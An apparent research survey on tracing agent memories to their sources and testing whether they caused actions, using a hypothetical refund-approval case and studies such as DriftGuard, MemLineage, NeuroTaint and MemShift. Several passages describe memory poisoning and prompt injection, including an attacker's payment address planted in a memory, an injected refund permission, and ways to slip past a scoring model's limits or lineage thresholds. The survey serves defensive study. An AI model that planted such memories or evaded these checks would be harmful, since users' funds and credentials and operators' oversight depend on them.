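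Investigators who blame the memory that looks most suspicious or most relevant may pick the wrong one. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent with five retrieved memories. One looks odd and scores highly on relevance and attention (how much weight the model gives to a piece of text), but is harmless. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Neutralising the routine one is the only change that stops the agent from sending the user's credentials to the attacker.

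To find such memories, Pan and colleagues restore the state before an action and have a language model rewrite one memory at a time, removing the suspected instruction and keeping the harmless facts. They run the agent with the original memory and with the rewritten one, repeat this several times, and take a majority vote on whether the action changed, an attack or a rule violation disappeared, or the task now succeeded. Each memory needs its own set of replays, which is too slow while a customer waits, so they use the results to train a smaller model that predicts which memories are risky without any replay. An investigator can use these predictions to choose which memories to test, but still needs to test them.

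Two other designs simply compare results with and without memory. *ConMem* (2026) compares an answer written with access to a memory to one written without it. One judge picks the better answer without knowing which had the memory, and a separate judgement covers whether the memory made the difference. If the answer didn't use the memory, the effect counts as neutral even when one answer is better, because answers vary anyway. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes an optional check that attributes an unsafe response to memory only if the agent is unsafe with its memory and safe with an empty one.

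A single pair of runs is weak evidence, though. With the invented refund numbers, Model B would pay with the memory and not pay without it in only about 77% of pairs (0.90 × 0.85), so the check would miss a real cause nearly a quarter of the time. If Model B instead paid half the time with or without the memory, a quarter of pairs would still make the memory look like the cause.

### Two memories that are each enough

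Replay can also mislead when a firm does it carefully. Suppose that, before the refund, Model B had read the Northfield memory in some other session and stored one of its own: "Northfield's refunds need no sign-off." The prompt then contained both. Again with invented numbers:

| Memories in the prompt | Payments in 20 runs |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 18 |
| Only the first | 18 |
| Only the second | 18 |
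| Neither | 3 |

The number of payments changes only when the team removes both memories, so each appears harmless if the team removes one at a time.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It takes every order in which the memories could join the prompt, notes how much each one adds when it arrives, and averages:

```
first memory arrives first:     90% - 15%  =  75 points
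first memory arrives second:    90% - 90%  =   0 points

Shapley value:  (75 + 0) / 2  =  37.5 points
```

The second memory also gets 37.5 points, so the two together account for the full 75. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), an overview of such methods, notes that Shapley values can reveal both redundancy and synergy between events. The published test in *Causal Agent Replay* covers only the opposite case, in which a failure needs two bad steps together. Testing one step at a time can then attribute the whole failure to each step, while Shah's method assigned the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a total of about 0.91. The test used a small synthetic model with a known answer, so it shows that the arithmetic is right but not that the method works on real agents.

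Each added memory doubles the number of runs needed. Five memories have 32 combinations, which takes 640 runs at 20 runs per combination, and prompts with more memories require sampling the combinations. An equal split is also only a convention for sharing credit. It doesn't show which memory Model B relied on that day, and there may be no fact about which one it was.

### Random variation and faulty copies

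Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't fully remove the variation, because a hosted model's arithmetic can vary slightly with the other requests the server is handling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one hosted model, and the replies differed in all four comparisons. On a model server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. A firm using a hosted model should therefore compare rates over many runs.

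The runs with the original memory need repeating too, because they may not reproduce what happened. Canale and Soulis collected 78 failed runs on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. They restored each run to the point before its first irreversible action and had the agent take the same action again. In 16 of the 78, the agent then succeeded at least twice in five tries, without any correction. If someone had also edited a memory in those runs, the edit could easily have been credited with the success. *ReplayRCA* therefore always subtracts the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action.

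Errors in saving and restoring the situation are harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, using a fixed script in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved the environment at 24 points and compared each restored copy with the original run. The copies had the same hash as the saved state and started from the same seed, yet their runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the random-number generator's position in its sequence. Once they saved that as well, the differences disappeared.

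The usual checks would have missed the fault. Five restored copies agreed with one another every time because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final task score never changed. To detect it, the team has to compare a restored copy with the original run or with a separate rerun from the beginning.

### A changed outside world

By the time the finance team investigates, Northfield has already received its refund. If Model B looks up the account during a replay, it will see the refund and may refuse a second one for that reason. The team also can't let it send another £2,400 each time it decides to pay. The replay has to use saved or simulated answers from the firm's systems, and these won't cover anything new that Model B does, such as messaging a manager who wasn't part of the original run. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. Canale and Soulis avoid the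 problem by building an artificial back office in which every tool gives the same result each time, and they check that each restored run reproduces every observation exactly, but a real company's systems rarely allow that.

A less obvious error arises if the memory had already changed something outside the prompt. Suppose that a week before the refund, Model B read the Northfield memory and marked the account "pre-approved" in the customer database. The team removes the memory from the prompt and replays the decision, but the mark remains and Model B pays every time. The memory appears to have had no effect, although it led to the mark and therefore to the refund. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain, editing only what the agent reads measures a direct effect, with everything else left unchanged. To measure the total effect, the team must restart from a point before the memory had any effect,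 or change the prompt and the database together.

An AI system's earlier actions can have a large effect on its later performance by changing the environment it works in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to work with the code their earlier fixes had left behind. In conversations, a wrong answer can also change the user's next question. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates this effect from the effect of stored memory by using four versions of a conversation, in which the error enters the stored memory, the next question, both or neither.

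Starting earlier means that every later step also varies. Shah points out that an irrelevant early step can therefore appear to matter when it is rerun. His rule is to attribute the outcome to the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes it. This finds the point at which Model B committed to paying, which may come well after the memory first affected the model.

And if the vendor has retired Model B, the firm can only test some other model.

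### What the records still contribute

The records are still useful because they narrow down which memories to test. Suppose the firm's store holds 4,000 memories and the retrieval log shows that five were in the prompt. Testing those five one at a time, with 20 runs for each and 20 for the original prompt, takes 120 runs. Without the log, the team would have to test all 4,000, which would take more than 80,000 runs. It would also have to guess the rest of the prompt, so it would no longer be testing the same decision.

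Records are also better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If a memory was not in the prompt, it can't have affected Model B directly during that run. It could still have acted indirectly, through something that an earlier run changed, such as the "pre-approved" mark. A lineage graph that includes the agent's actions would show where to look. Lineage also helps with redundant memories, because if the store records that Model B's memory descends from Model A's, the team knows to remove them together.

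*ReplayRCA* suggests that a full trace is quite useful for diagnosing a failure when the diagnosis is then tested. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the complete records of 62 failed runs on back-office tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Each model could change one action, after which the original agent continued. The best model's choices raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The score measures whether a repair works, and a working repair may not be at the step where the trouble began. This may be enough for a firm that mainly wants to handle the next refund correctly.

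The firm can do most of its cleanup without a causal explanation, but it needs one to choose a lasting fix. If Model B would have paid a valued customer anyway, cleaning up the memory store won't prevent the next mistake, and the firm should put the approval rule into its refund software instead.

### No benchmark covers the whole chain

Nobody can yet say how well any memory system would handle a case like this. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries that bear on provenance, and none tests the whole chain from evidence through memory to action and repair. They sorted the benchmarks into six families, none of which has strong coverage of the links between events or of recovery from errors. The only two dedicated memory benchmarks in the catalogue, LoCoMo and MemoryArena, test whether an agent can remember and use information, but not whether a memory can be traced to its source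 or whether it caused a later action.

The catalogue is not exhaustive, and some newer work covers parts of the chain. *ReplayRCA* tests the step from an action to its outcome, and *DriftGuard* tests the step from a retrieved memory to an action. Ding and colleagues propose a pilot protocol that scores an agent on how it changes its stored data and recovers from errors, as well as on the quality of its answers.

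Wang and colleagues argue that more tasks of the current kind won't fill the gap, which is a lack of labelled links and of runs that other people can replay. Labelling links is difficult because annotators can reasonably draw different graphs of the same run. If two memories were each enough to cause a payment, one annotator might link both to the payment and another might link neither. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph that fits the agreed conventions, scoring each link separately, or keeping only a minimal set of links that is enough to explain the outcome under replay. With the last option, the graph would include only one of those two memories, so it wouldn't show that either was enough.

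## Do recorded sources match what shaped the memory?

The Northfield record accurately lists the 40 emails in Model A's prompt and separately lists the three that Model A cited. Model A almost certainly drew on fewer than 40 emails to write the memory. Three is a plausible number, but the cited emails may be the wrong ones, because the software can't log which emails Model A used.

If a memory's list of sources includes one that had no effect on it, the firm may throw out a good memory when that source turns out to be false. If the list omits a source that did have an effect, the firm can find the false email, delete everything linked to it and still leave the bad memory in place.

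There are at least six ways to fill in the list:

| Method | What it needs | Usual mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record everything in the prompt | A log of the prompt | Too many parents |
| Ask the writer model to cite | An instruction in the prompt | A wrong parent, perhaps a missing one |
| Ask a second model to score each source | An extra model call for each write | Too many with a low threshold, too few with a high one |
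| Read attention weights | Access to the model's internals | Unknown for memories |
| Remove sources and recompute | Dozens of extra runs and the model's word probabilities | Too few parents |
| Match the texts afterwards | Saved sources and a measure of similarity | Too many on the same topic, too few after heavy rewriting |

### Everything in the prompt

A log of the prompt shows without guesswork which sources the model was given, but most of its links mean only that a source could have contributed. Wang and colleagues call these "candidate" links. A firm can reduce the number of possible sources by giving the model fewer emails at a time. With one email per prompt, the batch contains only one possible parent, but Model A could not then combine the account manager's email with the finance team's. If a later job merged the resulting memories, it would again be unclear which of them had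 contributed to the merged memory.

Even a complete log omits what the model learned in training. To measure this influence, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, asked models questions with five retrieved passages in the prompt. They then changed a value in the answer, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages, and asked again. A model that still gave the old value had relied on its training instead of the passages.

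The share of answers that came from training rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest tested, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share also depended on how implausible the false date was. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it moved by more than a century. All the models are small by current standards, and the questions were about public facts. Model A can't have learned Northfield's refund terms in training, so this error is probably rarer for a firm's private business. Model A could still have learned a general idea in training, such as that companies often waive approval for good customers.

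### Asking the writer model to cite

Citations are easy to produce, and the list is short enough to read. But a cited document can support an answer the model would have given without it, which makes the citation correct but not faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates this with the capital of Germany. A model that can name the capital without any document may still cite one that happens to mention it.

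In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of the answers that came from training and 93–98% of those that came from the passages. A citation therefore gives almost no information about whether an answer came from training or from the passages.

Automatically checking whether the cited passage supports a claim may not reveal where the claim came from. Abbas and colleagues used a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and it identified answers that came from training no better than chance. Three other checkers did no better. They suggest that a model answering from training picks a passage that agrees with it, but that can't explain this result, because they had removed the old value from every passage. For one model, none of the 35 answers from training cited a passage containing the value, yet the checker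 rated those answers as slightly better supported than the rest. A careful person would have noticed the wrong date, but in ordinary use the passage and the model's training usually agree, so even a careful person would see no discrepancy.

A model can also change which source it cites while giving the same answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer questions from five passages with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words of a sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article was still in the prompt.

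This happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly. The test supports the claim that a few planted matching words can attract roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. Khan and Bhuyan conclude more broadly that about that share of citations is unfaithful, but most documents contain no planted words.

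Email is an exception, because replies quote the messages they answer. If the account manager had replied to the outside email with its text quoted underneath, Model A might have cited the reply, and the record would then list the firm's own staff as the source of an outsider's claim. A character span would help by pointing the finance team to the quoted lines.

Neither experiment measured how often a model leaves out one of several sources it used. That matters for the Northfield memory, which may combine two or three emails.

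### Asking a second model to score each source

Another option is to have a second model read the new memory and its possible parents, then score how strongly each parent influenced the text. The second model sees only the texts, so its scores measure how well each parent fits the memory, not whether the writer model used it. For Northfield, it would probably score the outside email highest because only that email grants the permission, even if Model A had reached its conclusion from the two internal emails.

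In *CiteEval* (2025), GPT-4o's citation scores for individual statements had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, accounting for about half of the variation in those ratings. The humans were also rating citation quality, so this isn't evidence about the sources' influence. *CiteEval* also found that distinguishing retrieved text from the model's own knowledge was a major source of error.

If the sources include an attacker's email, the scoring model has to read it too, and the email may contain instructions aimed at that model. *MemLineage* passes each source as quoted data, tells the scoring model that the data are not instructions, and by default limits it to 20 sources of up to 2,000 characters each. These limits make the model harder to overwhelm, but they would exclude half of the 40 emails in the Northfield batch. An attacker could also put the important sentence after the first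 2,000 characters of a long message, where the model would not read it.

A timeout in the call to the second model could also make a memory look more trustworthy than it is. When the call times out, the software assigns the source a low score, which *MemLineage* describes as the safe choice. But under the default rule, a source that scores at or below the threshold has no effect on the memory's trust level.

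### Long chains and the choice of threshold

The threshold becomes harder to choose when agents keep rewriting each other's memories. Suppose the outside email leads to the Northfield memory, and agents then rewrite that memory four times, each time from the latest version, so that five links connect the email to the newest memory. In MemLineage the email's untrusted label passes along the chain only while every link scores above the threshold, so one low-scoring link is enough to keep the label from reaching the newest memory.

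Ouyang and Hou tested this with a script in place of a real scoring model. In the schedule that shows the problem best, the first link scores 0.9 and each later link scores 0.7 times the one before:

```
link 1:  0.9            =  0.900
link 2:  0.9 × 0.7      =  0.630
link 3:  0.9 × 0.7^2    =  0.441
link 4:  0.9 × 0.7^3    =  0.309
link 5:  0.9 × 0.7^4    =  0.216
```

Any threshold of 0.216 or more loses the original source at the fifth link. A threshold of 0.5 loses it at the third, though it might seem cautious to a firm that tested only one link and saw a score of 0.9. A higher threshold gives less protection, which is easy to get wrong because it sounds stricter. The study tested thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30 but nothing in between, so it recommends 0.10 or lower for chains of five links.

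The steady decline is an assumption. Each score compares a memory with its immediate parent, and a fourth rewrite may resemble the third as closely as the second resembled the first. If every link scored 0.7, they would all pass a threshold of 0.3, and the source would never be lost. Long chains are risky even without a decline, because one low score breaks the chain. If each link had an independent 90% chance of scoring above the threshold, all five would do so only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

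A break in the chain is serious because MemLineage trusts a memory by default if it has no link above the threshold. The fifth memory would get level 0, the same as a request from the user, even though its content came from an outsider.

*MemLineage* offers three stricter settings, and works out their cost on the four harmless tasks from its scripted tests:

| Stricter setting | Harmless tasks still allowed |
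| --- | --- |
| Refuse sensitive actions based on memories without parents | 3 of 4 |
| Count every declared link with a score above zero | 4 of 4 |
| Use a lower threshold for summaries of summaries | 4 of 4 |

The first setting blocks one task, the email based on a user's own stored reminder. The other two settings block none of the four tasks, but these tasks involve very few sources. In a batch of 40 emails, a score of 0.01 for the outside email would mark an unrelated memory as untrusted under the second setting. If the scoring model rarely gave an exact zero, the result would be almost the same as recording everything in the prompt.

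### Looking inside the model and removing sources

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that checking whether a model used the document it cited requires looking inside the model. The simplest internal measure is attention, and *MemLineage* describes a version that adds up the attention each source receives across the whole model. The firm needs access to the model's internals to do this, which excludes most hosted models.

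*MemLineage* describes attention as the strongest of its three methods but reports no results for it. The attention sum, as written, can also exceed 1, so a firm would have to rescale it before comparing it with a threshold. If the software summed attention over all the words of each email, long emails would tend to get higher totals simply because of their length. For the airline-booking agent in *DriftGuard*, the memory that got the most attention was harmless.

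Removal tests leave the model's internals alone and change what it reads. A method called ContextCite, which *SelfCite* (2025) describes, removes random sets of sources and calculates how likely the model would be to produce the original text each time:

```
f(v) = p(original text | only the sources that v keeps)
```

`v` is a list of ones and zeros, one for each source. ContextCite then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from `v`, with a separate weight for each source. A source has a large weight if the text becomes much less likely without it. The method typically takes 32 to 256 extra runs for each text, so a job that wrote 50 memories a night would need at least 1,600 extra runs. It also needs the model's word probabilities, which hosted models often don't provide.

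Removal tests tend to give real sources too little credit, for two reasons. If two emails contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, as with the two redundant memories in the refund replay. Removing a source can also change little if the model had already learned the same information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the second problem by training three models on part of a collection of cybersecurity texts. They then applied ContextCite and three other attribution methods to prompts that mixed texts from the training set with texts new to the models.

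After the training, the scores from three of the four methods fell, and all four methods ranked the sources differently. Trinh and colleagues also adapted the scores to predict whether the model had learned a text in training or was seeing it for the first time. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Abbas and colleagues got a similar result with their changed dates. ContextCite scored 0.51 at telling answers from training apart from answers from the passages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

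Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the investigator wants to know. If the question is whether the email was necessary, a low score is correct when the model would have written the same sentence without it. Trinh and colleagues count the low score as a failure because the email is still good evidence for the sentence, and a firm that discarded the email could no longer check the memory.

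### Matching the texts afterwards

A firm can also compare the finished memory with the saved sources, without running the model again. *LMLineage*, from Lenovo, does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can measure how similar two texts are. For each sentence the agent wrote, the tool does the following:

1. It finds the stretch of words, or "window", in each source that best matches the sentence word by word.
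2. It compares the meaning of each window with the meaning of the sentence.
3. It names the source with the most similar window.
4. It uses the similarity as its confidence and assigns whatever is left over to the model's own knowledge.

In the captured session mentioned earlier, the 28% that the tool attributed to the model was therefore only a remainder. A looser paraphrase of the prompt would have left a larger remainder, even if the model had added nothing.

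The test set has 71 sentences from answers to ten questions in Chinese. A language model proposed a source for each sentence, and a person reviewed the proposals. The researchers then had three other models answer the same ten questions and scored the tool on those answers. They compared it with a simpler method that matches each output sentence with every single sentence in the sources:

| Model that wrote the answers | Window matching | Line-by-line matching |
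| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4o-mini (63 sentences) | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| qwen3.8-27b (65 sentences) | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| deepseek-v4-flash (70 sentences) | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Line-by-line matching took at least 17 times as long, and the extra comparisons made it less accurate. A web page in the test had 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user's question had two or three. Suppose each irrelevant sentence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking more similar than the true source. The chance that at least one does is about 95% for a page with 3,000 sentences, compared with 0.3% for a question with three. Line-by-line matching therefore attributes sentences that came from the question to the long page. Window matching allows each source only one candidate, which reduces the long page's advantage but probably doesn't remove it, since that candidate is still picked from more windows.

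This explanation is plausible, but the published figures only partly test it. They include how many sentences from the web each method correctly recognised, and the methods recognised the same number on two of the three models. The number of sentences each method wrongly assigned to the web would be a better test, but *LMLineage* doesn't report it.

The accuracy figures need some caution too:

- They cover only three types of source: the user's prompt, the web and the model itself. All three refund emails would be the same type, so the figures reveal nothing about choosing between them.
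- The sample is small. For gpt-4o-mini, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. For deepseek-v4-flash, the two methods differ by six sentences.
- *LMLineage* doesn't explain how labels for one model's sentences apply to the different sentences that other models wrote.
- In replays of longer conversations, accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.63.
- The tool's confidence is a poor guide to which type of source is right. It differed from the actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average.

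In the incident-tracing demonstration, the tool can trace a destructive command back to a planted web fragment because it stores each output sentence with the position and length of its best window. This was probably an easy case if the command closely resembled the planted text and little else in the session. In a separate test, the tool identified the user's question as the source instead of the web page in seven of ten conversations, presumably because a question and its answer share a topic.

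### Paraphrase and repeated summarising

Text matching gets harder each time a model rewrites the text. *LMLineage* reports that its similarity score falls only from 1.00 to 0.95 when three quarters of the words in a text are replaced at random, while a score based on exact wording falls to 0.26. The researchers treat this as a strength, but a text with most of its words replaced at random has lost much of its meaning, so a score of 0.95 may also mean that the measure misses large differences between texts.

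The largest test is in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces NeuroTaint, a tool for detecting when untrusted content reaches an agent's later actions, including through memory. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to each source and looks for it in the action. If the code isn't there, the tool looks for shared wording, then for similar meaning, first in the whole source and then in small pieces of it. As a last resort, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action without the source. The answer is a prediction, because nobody reruns the agent without the source.

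The benchmark has 400 scenarios, and in half of them the content is supposed to reach the action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. The main groups were:

| How the source reached the action | Found |
| --- | --- |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 of 60 |
| Scattered fragments | 15 of 15 |
| Memory from another session or agent | 28 of 30 |
| Influence on the choice of action, with no visible content | 37 of 40 |
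| Several rounds of paraphrase | 35 of 42 |

Repeated paraphrase caused the most misses. Cai and colleagues don't break the 42 cases down by number of rewrites, so they can't show how quickly the signal fades.

The false alarms are more worrying for the Northfield case, because its three emails are all about refunds. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the action was about the same topic as the untrusted source but didn't come from it. It raised only two false alarms in the other 186 scenarios where nothing from the source should have reached the action. Its 92% precision therefore depends on the benchmark having few same-topic cases. If those cases had made up half of the 200 negative scenarios, precision would have been about 65% at the same error rates.

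The labels also have a weakness, because they record what each scenario was designed to do. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended cases, partly because the model ignored some planted instructions, so those instructions never affected the agent's action.

### How far to rely on each kind of link

The finance team can draw different conclusions from a source's presence on a parent list and from its absence:

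| How the link was made | If the source is on the list | If it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged from the prompt | The model received it | The model did not receive it directly in that run |
| Cited by the writer model | Worth reading first | Still a suspect if it was in the prompt |
| Scored by a second model | Worth reading first | Still a suspect, especially in a long batch |
| Attention | A weak hint | No conclusion |
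| Removal test | Probably affected the wording, if the effect is large | May be redundant, or already known to the model |
| Text match | Strong for a distinctive string, weak for a shared topic | Weak evidence after several rewrites |

A distinctive string is text that appears in only one source, such as an account number. The seven-word Northfield memory contains no such string. If it had included an unusual bank account number from the outside email, the team could be nearly sure where that detail came from.

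Agreement between methods adds less confidence than one might expect, because the writer's citation, the second model's score and the text match are all sensitive to similar wording and can easily be wrong in the same way. Rerunning the nightly summary with and without the outside email is a more direct test.

For cleanup, the firm should use both lists. The 40 inputs determine which memories might need checking when an email turns out to be false, and the cited links suggest which to check first. To keep the two apart, the record can mark each link with the method behind it, much as Wang and colleagues propose:

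```
{ "ref": "email-0326", "method": "cited by writer" }
{ "ref": "email-0326", "method": "in prompt" }
```

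## Does lineage help keep memories correct after a change?

The main practical reason to link memories to their sources is to find the ones that may need correcting when something changes. Suppose the finance team changes its rule so that only refunds under £200 can skip approval. Software can follow the links from the team's original email to the Northfield memory, and from there to anything Model B wrote after reading it. Without the links, someone would have to search the whole store for memories about refunds.

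After finding the memory, a system still has to write a correct new version. If Model A leaves out the £200 limit, as it left out "small" the first time, the firm will have found the right memory but replaced it with another false one. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't show whether the system failed to find the memory or failed to rewrite it correctly.

### How MemShift separates the two steps

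Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, built a benchmark that measures each step. They generated synthetic "worlds", each covering a year in one invented person's life. A world has about 1,500 to 1,650 events, spread over emails, chat messages, a calendar, contacts, tasks and notes. From these records, a model derives 48 memories:

- 42 are plain facts, such as a contact's employer or the due date of a task.
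- Six are values that depend on the person's own rules. For example, an "important contact" might be someone who attended at least five of the person's one-off meetings in the last 90 days. The others are close friends, active projects, working hours, VIP senders and overdue tasks.

A program computes the correct values from the underlying records before any text exists, and another program compares the answers with those values, so no language model acts as judge. At the end of month nine, the world splits into copies that differ by only one change. Questions follow one, two, four and eight weeks later.

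| Change | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Source revision | Ordinary events alter the records behind about a fifth of the memories |
| Deletion | Half of the memories taken from a recurring event, task or contact card lose their record |
| Redefinition | Half of the person's rules change, but no record does |
| Writer switch | Another model takes over writing the memories |
| Export | The memories move to another product |

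To check that the benchmark works, Xu and colleagues built a memory system in which they could control detection and repair separately. For detection, they gave each memory a key that stores the state of its inputs when the memory was written. If the inputs no longer match the key, the software marks the memory as out of date and has it rebuilt. Without keys, the system only adds memories as new records arrive.

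Either the writer model repairs a memory by rewriting it from a selection of records, or a program recomputes the value exactly. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, was the main writer and also answered the questions.

### The arithmetic of detection and repair

For the memories whose correct value has changed, Xu and colleagues relate the two steps by an identity:

```
accuracy = (1 − m) r + m a
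```

- `m` is the share of changed memories that the system failed to mark as out of date after their latest change.
- `r` is the share of marked and rebuilt memories that lead to a correct answer.
- `a` is the share of unmarked memories that lead to a correct answer anyway, perhaps because the system has since added a newer memory on the same subject.

Here are the results for the rule-based memories after a redefinition:

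```
no key:                   0 × r         +  1 × 7.5%    =   7.5%
key, model rebuilds:      0.997 × 6.7%  +  0.003 × a   ≈   6.7%
key, program rebuilds:    0.997 × 100%  +  0.003 × a   ≈  99.7%
```

When the model did the repair, detecting almost every change made no measurable difference (the drop from 7.5% to 6.7% is too small to distinguish from chance). When a program computed the values, the same detection raised accuracy from 62% without a key to 99.7% with one.

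In one test world, the old rule counted a project as active if it had an open task, so Beacon, Delta Migration and Horizon Audit qualified. The new rule required a task created or updated in the last 14 days, which left only Horizon Audit. The system without a key kept the old list, and the model gave no answer when asked. With a key, the software correctly marked the list as out of date, but Qwen3.5-9B replaced it with all three old projects and a fourth, Garnet. The program correctly returned only Horizon Audit.

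### Detection helps most with plain facts and deletions

Redefinitions are the worst case for keys. This table gives the accuracy on changed memories when Qwen3.5-9B did all the rebuilding:

| Change | Rule-based, no key | Rule-based, key | Plain facts, no key | Plain facts, key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source revision | 10.2% | 16.2% | 83.7% | 89.1% |
| Redefinition | 7.5% | 6.7% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
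| Deletion | 4.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 68.1% |

A redefinition doesn't alter plain facts, so the facts in that row changed for other reasons.

The large gain is for plain facts after a deletion. The system withdrew memories whose records had been deleted when it had a key, but went on using them when it didn't. Even with a key, in about a quarter of the deletion cases, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a new value instead of writing that there was none.

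Part of this gain only makes up for a problem that storing memories creates. A system that stored no memories and ran a keyword search over the current records for every question scored 86% on the same facts, but 7% or less on changed rule-based values. Before any change, it was also about 26 percentage points less accurate overall than the system with keys and exact recomputation, which used 3.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

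### Why a list of past sources misses later ones

The keys in those results covered whole sources, so a key on the calendar changes whenever anything in the calendar does. Xu and colleagues also tested a narrower key based on the records the writer model cited, which is closer to the three links in the Northfield record. This citation key missed 16.9% of changed memories after a source revision and 32.4% after a redefinition.

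The key also stores the version of the rule, and it caught all 222 changes that a new rule caused. The changes it missed came in the following weeks, nearly all because a record became relevant after the model had written the memory or because a record became too old to count.

Suppose the model lists Ana, Ben and Chloé as important contacts and cites their meetings. Dana has been to four meetings. When she attends a fifth, the list becomes wrong, although none of the cited records has changed. The record of Dana's fifth meeting didn't exist when the model wrote its citations, so the model couldn't have cited it. The list also becomes wrong if one of Ana's five meetings passes the 90-day limit, even though no record has been added or changed.

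Better attribution would therefore fix few of these misses. Even if the model had cited exactly the records it used, the list would not include records added later. Database researchers had the same problem in the 1970s and called these later records phantoms. They solved it by locking a condition, such as "all meetings in this period", instead of a list of existing rows.

A memory system can do something similar by storing which kinds of record a rule covers. On rule-based memories, this kind of key beat the citation key by about 30 percentage points. This seems harder to do for the Northfield memory, because no rule specifies which future emails would bear on it, and a key such as "anything about refunds" would probably flag many emails that don't matter.

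### What broader keys cost

A key on whole sources avoids most of these misses, but almost every source receives something new between one check and the next. The software therefore rebuilds nearly everything. After a source revision, the keys compare as follows:

| Key based on | Changed memories missed | Unchanged memories rebuilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records the model cited | 16.9% | About 36% |
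| Whole sources | At most 0.6% | 99.7% |
| True dependencies | None | 16.8% |

Xu and colleagues built the key in the last row from the benchmark's own answers, so a real system couldn't have it. They also counted its misses slightly more leniently. This key led to 764 rebuilds across the 20 worlds, compared with 3,800 for the key on whole sources, which shows how much work accurate lineage could save. Some of the 764 rebuilds still left the memory's value the same, because an input can change without altering the result.

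Whole-source keys give a firm little more than it would get from rebuilding its entire store on a schedule. Xu and colleagues tried such a refresh, which added new memories but left the old ones in place, and it did nearly as well as the key on rule-based memories. The key was clearly better for plain facts after a deletion, when the old memory needs to be removed.

Keys don't detect disagreements between sources either. In a small test, two current sources gave different employers or cities for the same contact. The correct response was to give no answer, but every version of the system gave one in all 20 cases.

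### Stronger writers and small programs

The result changes considerably when a better model writes the memories. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rule-based memories in ten of the worlds, adding a key raised accuracy on those memories by 30 to 39 percentage points, without exact recomputation.

Most of the remaining errors came from missing evidence. For each rebuild, the writer received about 6,000 tokens of selected records, which never included all those needed to work out close friends or VIP senders. Sonnet rebuilt 50% of changed rule-based memories correctly from these selections. When Xu and colleagues gave it every relevant record in a compact table, it rebuilt 92% correctly, compared with 97% for exact recomputation. That took up to 44,000 tokens for a single memory.

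Qwen3.5-9B scored only 7% even when given every record. It failed at working out the value, so better links to the evidence would not have helped. The 6.7% figure therefore reflects the limits of a small model, and a firm using a stronger one should expect much better results.

It takes less compute to have the model translate each rule into a short program that the software runs whenever the records change. Even when Qwen3.5-9B wrote the programs, the system correctly rebuilt 74% of rule-based memories after a source revision and 69% after a redefinition.

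The programs did worse than the model on facts whose source had disappeared. When a program's output replaced the model's after a deletion, the program's output nearly always came from a different record. For example, the program would return the due date of the most recently updated task in place of a deleted task's due date. Xu and colleagues recommend checking that the record a program uses still exists.

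### Exports and existing memory products

Keys also have to move with the memories. Xu and colleagues exported their system's memories to Portable Memory, a proposed open format, and loaded them into a second program. The copy performed the same as the original when the export included the keys, but without them it detected no later changes because it had nothing to compare the new records with. A firm could easily overlook the need to export the keys. Portable Memory and two similar formats carry provenance, but none of them records the version of the rule behind a memory.

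The benchmark also covered six existing memory systems. The release of Mem0 that Xu and colleagues tested only adds memories, so its `m` is 1 for every change. They tried deleting its memories whenever the source record changed. After a deletion, this raised accuracy on plain facts by 36 percentage points but made no clear difference to rule-based memories.

The results reveal nothing about Zep's method, because Graphiti stopped after 33 events when Qwen3.5-9B gave it badly formed output.

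### How far the MemShift results carry over

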